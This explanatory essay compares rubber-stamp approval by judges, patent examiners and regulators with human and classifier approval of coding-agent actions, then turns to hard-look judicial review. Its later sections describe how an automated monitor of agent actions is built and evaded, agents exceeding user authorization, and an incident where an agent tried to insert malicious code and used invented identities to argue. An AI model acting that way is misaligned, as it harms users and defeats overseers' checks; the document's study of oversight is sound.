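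The main criticism of the test is that it leaves out much of what a fair procedure is for. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that it emphasizes questions of technique rather than value. He later argued that accuracy matters partly because it serves respect for the people whom the decision affects. Cass (1986), reviewing that later work in *Due Process in the Administrative State*, noted that Mashaw's own approach also has to weigh competing claims, with no obvious way to do so. The objection matters little for an invoice, where the company mainly wants to avoid paying twice. It matters more if an AI agent decides disability claims. A hearing that never changed an outcome would have no value in the inequality above, but on Mashaw's view the claimant might still have a right to it.

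## Public bodies that approve almost everything

American police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home or a phone. An officer swears to a written statement called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The law requires a neutral judge because officers have a stake in solving their own cases, so a warrant is supposed to show that someone without that stake thought the search was justified, as well as give the police permission. Utah's judges eventually approve 98% of the applications they decide. That figure alone doesn't show whether they carefully review good applications or approve applications with little scrutiny.

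### Search warrants in Utah

Utah's electronic warrant system records, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when a judge first opens it and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records in *Unwarranted Warrants?* to examine 33,465 submissions that about 120 judges received between March 2017 and January 2020.

| Outcome | Submissions | Median review time (minutes:seconds) |
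|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 6:54 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 |

Judges approved just over 93% of first submissions. Officers can revise a refused application and try again, which brings the eventual approval rate to 98%. Including withdrawn applications lowers these rates to 90% and 97%. The eventual rate understates how often judges intervened, because it counts an application as approved even if a judge first sent it back and the officer improved it.

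One review in ten took a minute or less. Drunk-driving cases, in which police need a blood sample before the alcohol wears off, went fastest, but excluding them raises the median approval time only to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Resubmissions don't explain the speed either. Electronic filing is probably not the cause, since researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study led by Richard Van Duizend found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

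De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude from the Utah approval times that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That estimate depends on how fast judges read and how much they need to read. A judge reading at 350 words a minute, well above the average adult's 238, would finish the median affidavit of 979 words in 2 minutes 48 seconds, almost exactly the median approval time. But only about half of a typical affidavit sets out the facts of the case. The rest is standard material, such as the officer's qualifications, which a judge who has seen hundreds of affidavits may reasonably skip.

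Longer affidavits took hardly any longer to review, which is harder to explain. The correlation between length and review time was 0.07, and it was no higher when the researchers counted only the factual passages. A few very long reviews can weaken such a correlation, and length was a statistically significant predictor of review time once the researchers controlled for other factors. Even so, careful reading should have produced a much clearer pattern.

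Comparing judges is more informative than looking at the overall approval rate. Judges review whatever arrives during their shift, so those in the same district should see similar applications over time. Yet some approved nearly all of them and others fewer than 80%. If the applications really were similar, a gap of 20 percentage points means that the two judges' error rates add up to at least 20%. Either the lenient judge approved searches that lacked probable cause, or the strict one refused searches that had it, or both. Some borderline applications could reasonably go either way, which would account for part of the gap. But several officers told the researchers that they waited for a more favorable judge to come on shift before submitting applications. The strict judges may therefore have seen stronger applications, and the gap on similar applications may be wider.

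The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and the warrants that resulted. Roughly as they expected, most were justified and a few were not. In one case, police who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from both occupants, without explaining how DNA would help. In another, evidence about a single internet subscriber led to a warrant to search everyone living at the address. The researchers report "several" such cases without giving a count, so their reading doesn't yield an error rate.

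They then read 40 applications that judges had approved within a minute. One contained nearly 2,700 words, dense with facts, in support of a no-knock nighttime raid, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. In another, approved in 39 seconds, the officer or the software had entered a phone where the form asked for a place or person. The resulting warrant was for a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector, and it didn't name the owner. The mistake was probably harmless, but as written the warrant covered any phone that fit the description.

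The researchers acknowledge four main limits. Utah doesn't keep the text of refused applications for long, so they could read only approved ones. They had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval, or of how long a review should take. They timed each review from when the application was opened to when it was decided, including interruptions, so their figures overstate the time judges spent reading. The state's records may also contain errors.

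Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary said in April 2026 that it had pointed out methodological problems and inaccurate data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had not made the corrections it suggested. It also said that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That average is compatible with a three-minute median, because a few very long reviews raise an average but barely move a median. The researchers' own average was 9 minutes after they removed 17 extreme cases, and nearly 23 minutes with them.

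The complaint about inaccurate data could be more serious, but the statement that KSL NewsRadio quoted doesn't identify the errors. Some judges had told the researchers that the software sometimes logged them out during a review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this, but they concede that their data might not have revealed it.

### The FBI's Woods procedures

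A judge who reads every word of an application still has to trust that its facts are accurate. When the FBI asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor someone, its Woods procedures therefore require agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in the application.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Horowitz (2020) reminded the FBI's director in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of its Woods Procedures* that agents had made "fundamental and serious errors" in carrying out the Woods procedures for all four. After the 2019 report, his office sampled 29 other applications, all of which the court had approved. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security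 law, the Woods files for four of these were missing, and the other 25 files all contained errors or inadequately supported facts.

In the completed audit, released in 2021, the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) reported that the department had notified the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four material. The Hill's *Report finds ‘significant lapse’ in FBI’s management of surveillance warrants* adds that another 209 statements lacked adequate support, bringing the total to about 14 problems per application. The auditors also checked whether files existed for more than 7,000 applications. Klehm and Kurup (2021) report that at least 179 files were missing in whole or in part, while The Hill gives 183, probably because it includes the four from the sample.

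Since so few of the errors were material, the court may well have been right to approve most of the 29 applications. However, the Justice Department decided which errors in its own applications were material. Even with better compliance, an FBI agent could support every statement with a document and still leave out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind. The Page applications contained omissions as well as inaccuracies, and a complete Woods file would not necessarily have exposed the omissions. The files were more useful years after the court's decision, when they let auditors compare each statement with its source.

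### Patent examiners

The Utah data show that fast review and frequent approval occur together, but they don't establish that one causes the other. Research on patents comes closer to establishing a cause. An examiner at the US patent office searches earlier inventions and publications to decide whether an application describes something new and not obvious. The office allots an average of about 19 hours to each application, and gives examiners less time as they are promoted.

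Patent examiners get less time per application with each promotion. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and found that they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them as their time shrank. Because the study compared examiners with their own earlier records, the result can't simply reflect lenient people winning promotion. Experience is also unlikely to explain it, because examiners gain experience gradually, whereas their hours drop at each promotion.

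The additional patents that examiners granted after promotion were of below-average quality. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any examiner who grants more patents will approve applications closer to the borderline. Still, the inventions did not change when the examiner was promoted, so at least some decisions depended on the time available rather than the application.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

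The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers on it. The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to check everything, so the law lets it authorize a manufacturer's own employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA specialists did not know the full extent of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

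The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as part of an effective safety system. These conclusions are compatible. Delegating routine items can free specialists to work on dangerous ones, but the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's descriptions to identify which items were dangerous.

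### Why these reviewers seldom refuse

In all four cases, the reviewer worked mainly from material that the applicant had supplied. The target of a search or surveillance doesn't know about the application and can't answer it, and a competitor who knows of an earlier invention usually takes no part in a patent examination. Giving reviewers more time does not fully make up for this. Police in Louisville shot Breonna Taylor in her home in 2020 while carrying out a warrant from a judge who, according to press reports, had signed five warrants in 12 minutes. By reading more slowly, the judge might have noticed how little reason the application gave for entering without knocking, but probably would not have detected the officers' false statements in it, which later investigations found.

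Refusing also takes more effort than approving. A Utah judge can refuse an application as soon as one required element is missing, yet refusals took more than twice as long as approvals. Harder cases may explain part of the difference, but a judge who refuses also has to give a reason, whereas the software has already filled in most of the warrant for a judge who approves. A refused application is also likely to come back, since about 70% of those refused the first time were eventually approved. Judges deal with the same officers repeatedly and may want to stay on good terms with them. Patent examiners have to write out their grounds for a rejection, after which the applicant can amend the claims and try again. At Boeing, an employee who refused approval could delay their own employer's aircraft.

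A wrong approval, by contrast, seldom causes the reviewer any trouble. People rarely sue over an improper search, and judges are immune from damages. A court may admit evidence found under an invalid warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Most surveillance targets never learn that the government monitored them, and most patents never reach a court. The 737 MAX is the exception, because flying the aircraft exposed the error.

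Some proposed reforms address these causes better than others. Máximo Langer's review of the Utah study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists several of the study's proposals, including panels of judges for certain warrants and occasional random audits. A panel would still see only the officer's side, but audits would give judges reason to expect that someone might check their approvals later.

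### The Morgan cases

American courts make it hard to prove that an official signed a decision without considering it. The rules come from a long dispute over what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates, and the agents claimed that he had done so without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. The Secretary had to consider for himself the evidence that justified his decision, but he did not have to attend the hearing, and subordinates could collect and analyze the evidence.

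The Secretary, Henry Wallace, then testified that he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and talked to his officials. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order for a different reason, which was that the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's claims. It added that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required.

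Wallace later made a new decision about the rates, and the agents' lawyers again questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that the trial court should not have allowed the questioning. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a decision.

Officials have a duty to consider the evidence, but challengers usually can't question them about whether they did. Courts instead apply the presumption of regularity, assuming that officials carried out their duties properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a court may question officials after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior, and may need to if they made no formal findings that would explain the decision.

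This restraint is reasonable, because officials who had to defend in court how they read their files would have less time to govern, and their advisers might be less frank. But the presumption only assigns the burden of proof, and isn't evidence that a particular official read the file. Timestamps like Utah's do provide some evidence, without anyone having to question the judge.

Pasquale (2025) observes in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* that American law emphasizes explaining a decision, while Australian law imposes a duty to consider the material. In *Tickner v Chapman*, the court held that a minister legally required to consider people's representations could not rely on someone else's summary of them. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection*, which involved more than 700 pages of submissions, the court found that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on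 two men's cases and inferred that he could not have considered them properly.

### When a rubber stamp might be justified

Adam Samaha, a law professor, argues in *Rubber Stamps* (2025) that the case against rubber-stamping in government is "surprisingly limited". The abstract, reproduced in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, describes the practice as someone with formal authority following another person's views "without serious second thought". This definition is about how much the approver thinks, which differs from what a catch rate measures, because she can think hard about a misleading summary and still stop nothing.

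Samaha gives two main justifications for rubber-stamping. First, an official with far more decisions than she can examine may do well to follow competent advisers on minor matters and save her attention for important ones. Second, the law sometimes requires a particular official to sign even when she lacks the time or resources to decide personally, and rubber-stamping lets the work continue. Daniel Walters, reviewing the article in Jotwell, questions the first justification because, if an adviser's judgment is good enough to follow without checking, it would usually take less effort to give the adviser the authority and drop the extra step. Rubber stamps therefore make most sense when the law or a lack of resources rules out a better arrangement.

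Patents are a good test of the argument from cost because researchers have tried to estimate the costs on both sides. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), Mark Lemley argued that few patents ever matter commercially, so it is cheaper to let courts examine those few closely than to examine every application thoroughly. Frakes and Wasserman repeated the calculation in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), using measured effects of examination time where Lemley had relied on assumptions. They concluded that extra examination time would save more than it cost by reducing later spending on litigation and patent applications.

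Samaha's argument applies poorly to search warrants. It assumes that the adviser can be trusted to answer the question, but the law requires a judge's approval because police officers are not neutral. If the judge simply follows the officer, no independent person has made the decision. The argument is strongest where the adviser has no stake in the answer, and where a mistake would do little harm or someone would notice it in time to correct it.

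Where rubber-stamping does need to be reduced, Samaha finds that measures requiring few resources, such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods, have little effect. "Thoughtfulness audits" and live explanations work better but require more resources. In passages that Pasquale quotes, Samaha also notes that the people who want such audits often lack the power to impose them, and that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify. Auditors can avoid part of this second problem by counting the bad applications an approver let through, which doesn't require knowing what she was thinking.

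Samaha also warns that rubber-stamping will be easier to hide when machines can write the reasons. Pasquale discusses a plan in Nevada to have a Google AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed, but the ruling would come with full reasons whether or not she had read the transcript. Experts warned that a court can't replace the referee's judgment with its own, so a claimant might be unable to undo a mistake the referee had signed.

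## People and automated checks approving an agent's actions

The Utah judges each reviewed an average of about eight warrant submissions a month. A programmer who works with a coding agent can get far more approval requests than that in a single day, usually in the middle of other work. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code tested how well people handle such requests and compared their performance with that of an automated check.

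### What a permission prompt shows

In manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic gives the example of a command that runs a project's tests. The user sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and four possible answers:

- "Yes" lets the command run.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" also approves similar commands in the future. According to Anthropic, this permission is permanent for shell commands in the same project, but for file edits it ends with the session.
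- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs the command and hands later decisions to the automated check.
- "No" stops the command.

With two of these answers, users approve actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips nearly all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

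The prompt shows the exact command but not its effects. A request to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of someone's work, so the user has to know or find out which it is.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands.

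| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

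Fatigue within the session can explain only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work. Others may have read the command without recognizing the danger, or may not have cared what happened in someone else's test environment. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, which matters because a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who doesn't understand the command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case the decline partly reflects which testers got that far.

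Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. An engineer looking after her company's database would probably be more careful, but people also often take extra care when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if engineers working on their own projects caught such commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41%, less than half of what the check caught.

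More seriously, Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the same sessions, so the catch rates are hard to interpret. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about actions that look ordinary but are wrong for reasons only the user could know.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions for review, and the accounts involved had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't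 explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Here people were working on their own projects, which avoids the experiment's main weakness. In most of the harmful manual sessions, the user had presumably approved the action or created a rule that allowed it, so the log would list the action as authorized.

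But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, so the overall rates of harm can't be calculated. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, making the minimum higher for auto mode.

Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when those actions change important live systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The grading model could also have made mistakes, particularly in judging what a user had asked for. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

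### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also research a task and write a plan before it changes any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely.

Part of the contrast arises because users reject plans and single commands for different reasons. Anthropic's *permission modes* gives the negative answer to a plan as "No, keep planning", after which the user can tell the agent what to change. Many of these rejections are probably requests to revise a plan that may be sound. Users who refuse a single command are more often trying to stop something.

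Plans may also need changing more often than commands. An agent might choose sensible commands almost every time and still misread what a user wants in a third of its plans. The timing and subject of the decision probably matter too. The user sees a plan before the work starts, when changing direction takes little effort. The plan describes aims she can compare with her own, whereas judging a command often requires technical knowledge.

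Both figures are rejection rates, which don't show whether people catch more errors in plans. Anthropic could test this by planting a harmful step in some plans, as it did with commands. Even a well-reviewed plan doesn't settle every action the agent takes later, and one approval option switches the session to auto mode. Still, reviewing plans seems a better use of a person's attention, because no automated check can account for a preference the user has never expressed.

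### What the automated check examines

In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions before they run. Some actions never reach it, including those that only read files, others that Anthropic treats as routine, and those the user has approved through a narrow rule.

For the rest, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent's explanations could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool results could include hostile instructions from a file or web page. Including this material also made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest of these, but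 it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

By default, the check blocks the agent from sending sensitive data outside the project, mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems, and merging code that no person has approved. Users can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific permission. For example, a user who wants to let the agent force-push, which can overwrite a shared history of changes, must name the branch. Such an approval normally covers one action. Users can also add restrictions, such as "don't push", but the check may lose them when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a formal rule for users who need a guarantee.

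When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The check therefore mainly tests for danger and authorization. If a company put a similar check on the purchasing agent from the earlier example, the classifier would receive the instruction to pay suppliers' bills and the proposed payment of $18,400. It wouldn't receive the record of the March payment, even if the agent had found it in the ledger. Withholding tool results protects the check from manipulation, but here it would also hide the evidence that the bill had already been paid. Claude Code lets an organization's own software attach notes for the classifier to read. A company could supply its payment history this way, but only if it had already anticipated duplicate payments.

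### How often the automated check is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and adding the slower stage reduced this to 0.4%. However, it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

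With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The examples also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the change's history.

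Several outside groups have tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the check, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher miss rate, 81%. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the permitted targets or the level of risk. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* lists the tasks as deleting old branches of code, canceling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether each action was within the user's authorization, and people verified its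 judgments.

| Test | Bad actions missed | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% (separate sample) |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% (separate sample) |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester experiment | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research, artificial attacks after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
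| Ji and colleagues, only actions the check reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

More than a third of the actions in the Ji study were of a kind that the check is designed to skip, which raised the overall miss rate. But the check also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It refused 29.7% of the unauthorized actions and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so its approval was no evidence that an action was authorized.

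False refusals were also much more common for requests involving high-risk systems (34.8%) than low-risk ones (9.2%). This fits Anthropic's own diagnosis that the classifier is better at recognizing danger than at identifying what the user has permitted.

Ji and colleagues point out that the 81% and 17% figures don't contradict each other, because they come from very different sets of actions. They deliberately built hard cases, which are less common in ordinary work. They also ran their test by April 2026, before Anthropic reported its improvements in August. To learn its own miss rate, an organization would have to test the check on the kinds of requests its staff actually write, including vague ones.

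### How agents wear down their overseers

Approval fatigue is the tendency, after many requests, to stop paying attention to what one approves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes beyond fatigue, because working with agents gradually erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

They first argue that workload leads users to rely on shortcuts. While trying to finish her own task, the user also has to judge each proposed action, keep track of a plan with many steps and anticipate side effects, and the agent produces commands and explanations faster than she can read them. Experienced developers, for example, assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, or treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

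Over time, a person who reviews an agent's actions may lose the skill to review them well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. A programmer who seldom writes code may become worse at reviewing it, and a beginner may never acquire the skill.

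Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could also affect the agents, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favor such summaries and users will have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation, from developers' accounts of their own work, and from early studies of AI use, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The effect on training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues only suggest it and did not measure it.

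One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user only evaluates results, while an agent's user must authorize actions as a plan unfolds. That makes the task harder, but doesn't prove people can't learn it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Experience with last year's errors may not help a reviewer catch this year's.

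Their proposed remedies include:

- asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- grouping related actions so that the user can review them together
- leaving properties that need no judgment to automated checks
- scheduling breaks, and rotating people between tasks with and without AI
- keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from the output
- planting known errors, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training

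Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures on people overseeing agents. The planted errors, a form of seeded test, seem the best place to start because they would also show whether the other measures work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks, including that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Users may also dislike a system that makes them think harder.

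Automated approval could make people better or worse at reviewing an agent's actions. It spares them the routine prompts that tire them, but it also gives them less practice and leaves them less aware of what the agent has been doing. When Claude Code turns to the user after three actions in a row are blocked, the user has to decide about a disputed action after approving few of the steps that led to it. Anthropic tested people who were answering a steady stream of prompts, so its experiment can't show how well they handle an occasional difficult one.

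People sometimes catch an agent's harmful action. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent the institute was testing in July 2026 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. Reuters (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, a student outside the project, had spotted the code, warned the maintainer, and stood by his warning while the agent used invented identities to argue against him.

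### Approval within teams of agents

Organizations increasingly give a task to several agents at once, which multiplies the actions people have to oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before anything fails. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

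Their main test concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Agents had to use artificial patient records to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. On the 100 test records, catching 95% of cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

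With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others' gaps were 12 to 17 points. An organization therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

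Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. Across the models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points, and about 84% of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors.

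This is good evidence that the behaviors matter, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers did not control the behaviors directly, so something else could have influenced both the behaviors and the results. A Claude model identified the behaviors from the agents' records and had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

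The researchers tried several forms of review in which a programmer's work could not go forward until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another programmer or the manager. In some versions, the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

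Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file to fix a problem. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams back to roughly the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but left a gap of 8 points for one model on the news task. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, because it did not lead them to test more or notice more harm.

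These results come only from Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. No solution to the two software tasks met both goals, so a team with a lower safety score had struck a different balance, which is not always a mistake. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the standard.

The finding about responsibility could still be useful for ordinary approvals. If separate agents match a company's invoices, check its budget and send its payments, each can do its part correctly while none checks whether the company has already paid. The company could make one agent or employee responsible for that check, with access to the ledger and the power to stop the payment.

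## How courts test an agency's reasoning under hard-look review

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. The Clean Air Act let it control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", but government scientists disagreed about whether lead from car exhaust did so. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records that a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down as arbitrary. It thought the EPA had not shown that exhaust added measurably to the lead in people's bodies and so caused a significant health hazard. The full court upheld the rule in 1976. Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal voted with the majority but wrote separately to argue about how judges without scientific training should review a scientific decision.

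### Bazelon and Leventhal on judging science

In the opinions reproduced on Justia, a legal website, Bazelon argued that courts would improve decisions more by strengthening agencies' procedures than by checking their science. He considered judges "technically illiterate" and thought that if they weighed the studies themselves, judges with opposing views could each give a plausible but simplistic account of which ones mattered. He also thought good procedure helps prevent wrong decisions, because it brings facts to light and opens the agency's reasoning to criticism from scientists and the public. A court could still find a scientific decision irrational, but he wanted judges to be more hesitant where they understood less of the evidence.

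Leventhal argued that courts let Congress give agencies such broad powers because judges will check that an agency stays within its statute and does not act irrationally or discriminate. A judge who refuses to look at the substance removes that safeguard. He also thought judges could learn enough to review technical decisions. They already decide technical questions for themselves in patent cases, and reviewing an agency is less demanding because they must uphold a rational decision even if they would have decided differently. If the technical difficulties became too great, Congress could create specialized courts. He considered it a "charade" for judges to approve a decision without understanding it, and would have preferred no judicial review at all.

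In terms of the earlier formula, Bazelon doubted that judges refuse bad scientific decisions much more often than good ones. Both men thought the panel had been wrong to strike the rule down. Bazelon attributed the mistake to judges doing science, while Leventhal thought the panel had understood the science well enough but had misunderstood its own role in a field where knowledge is rarely certain.

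The case offers some support to each of them. Four judges of the full court dissented, finding the evidence for the rule too weak, although they had read the same record as the majority. On the other hand, a careful layperson could follow some of the scientific disputes. A scientist at Ethyl, one of the companies challenging the rule, had studied eight children suspected of carrying too much lead, to find out whether they had swallowed contaminated dust. Six did have high levels, but none had more than the normal amount of an isotope that is more common in dust than in paint, so the study concluded that the children had not eaten dust. The majority replied that this showed nothing about other children unless these six were typical.

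### From Overton Park to Vermont Yankee

Courts did not always examine an agency's reasoning so closely. In 1935 the Supreme Court said it would uphold a rule if "any state of facts reasonably can be conceived" that would justify it. Under this test, an agency needed little more than a plausible justification from its lawyer. Shapiro and Murphy report in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2016) that federal courts still applied the test in the 1960s.

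*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which concerned a highway through a Memphis park and also limited the questioning of officials, set a stricter test. A court had to ask whether the decision rested on "a consideration of the relevant factors" and whether there had been "a clear error of judgment". The agency had to have considered the matters its statute made relevant, and a court could no longer uphold a decision just because a good reason for it might exist.

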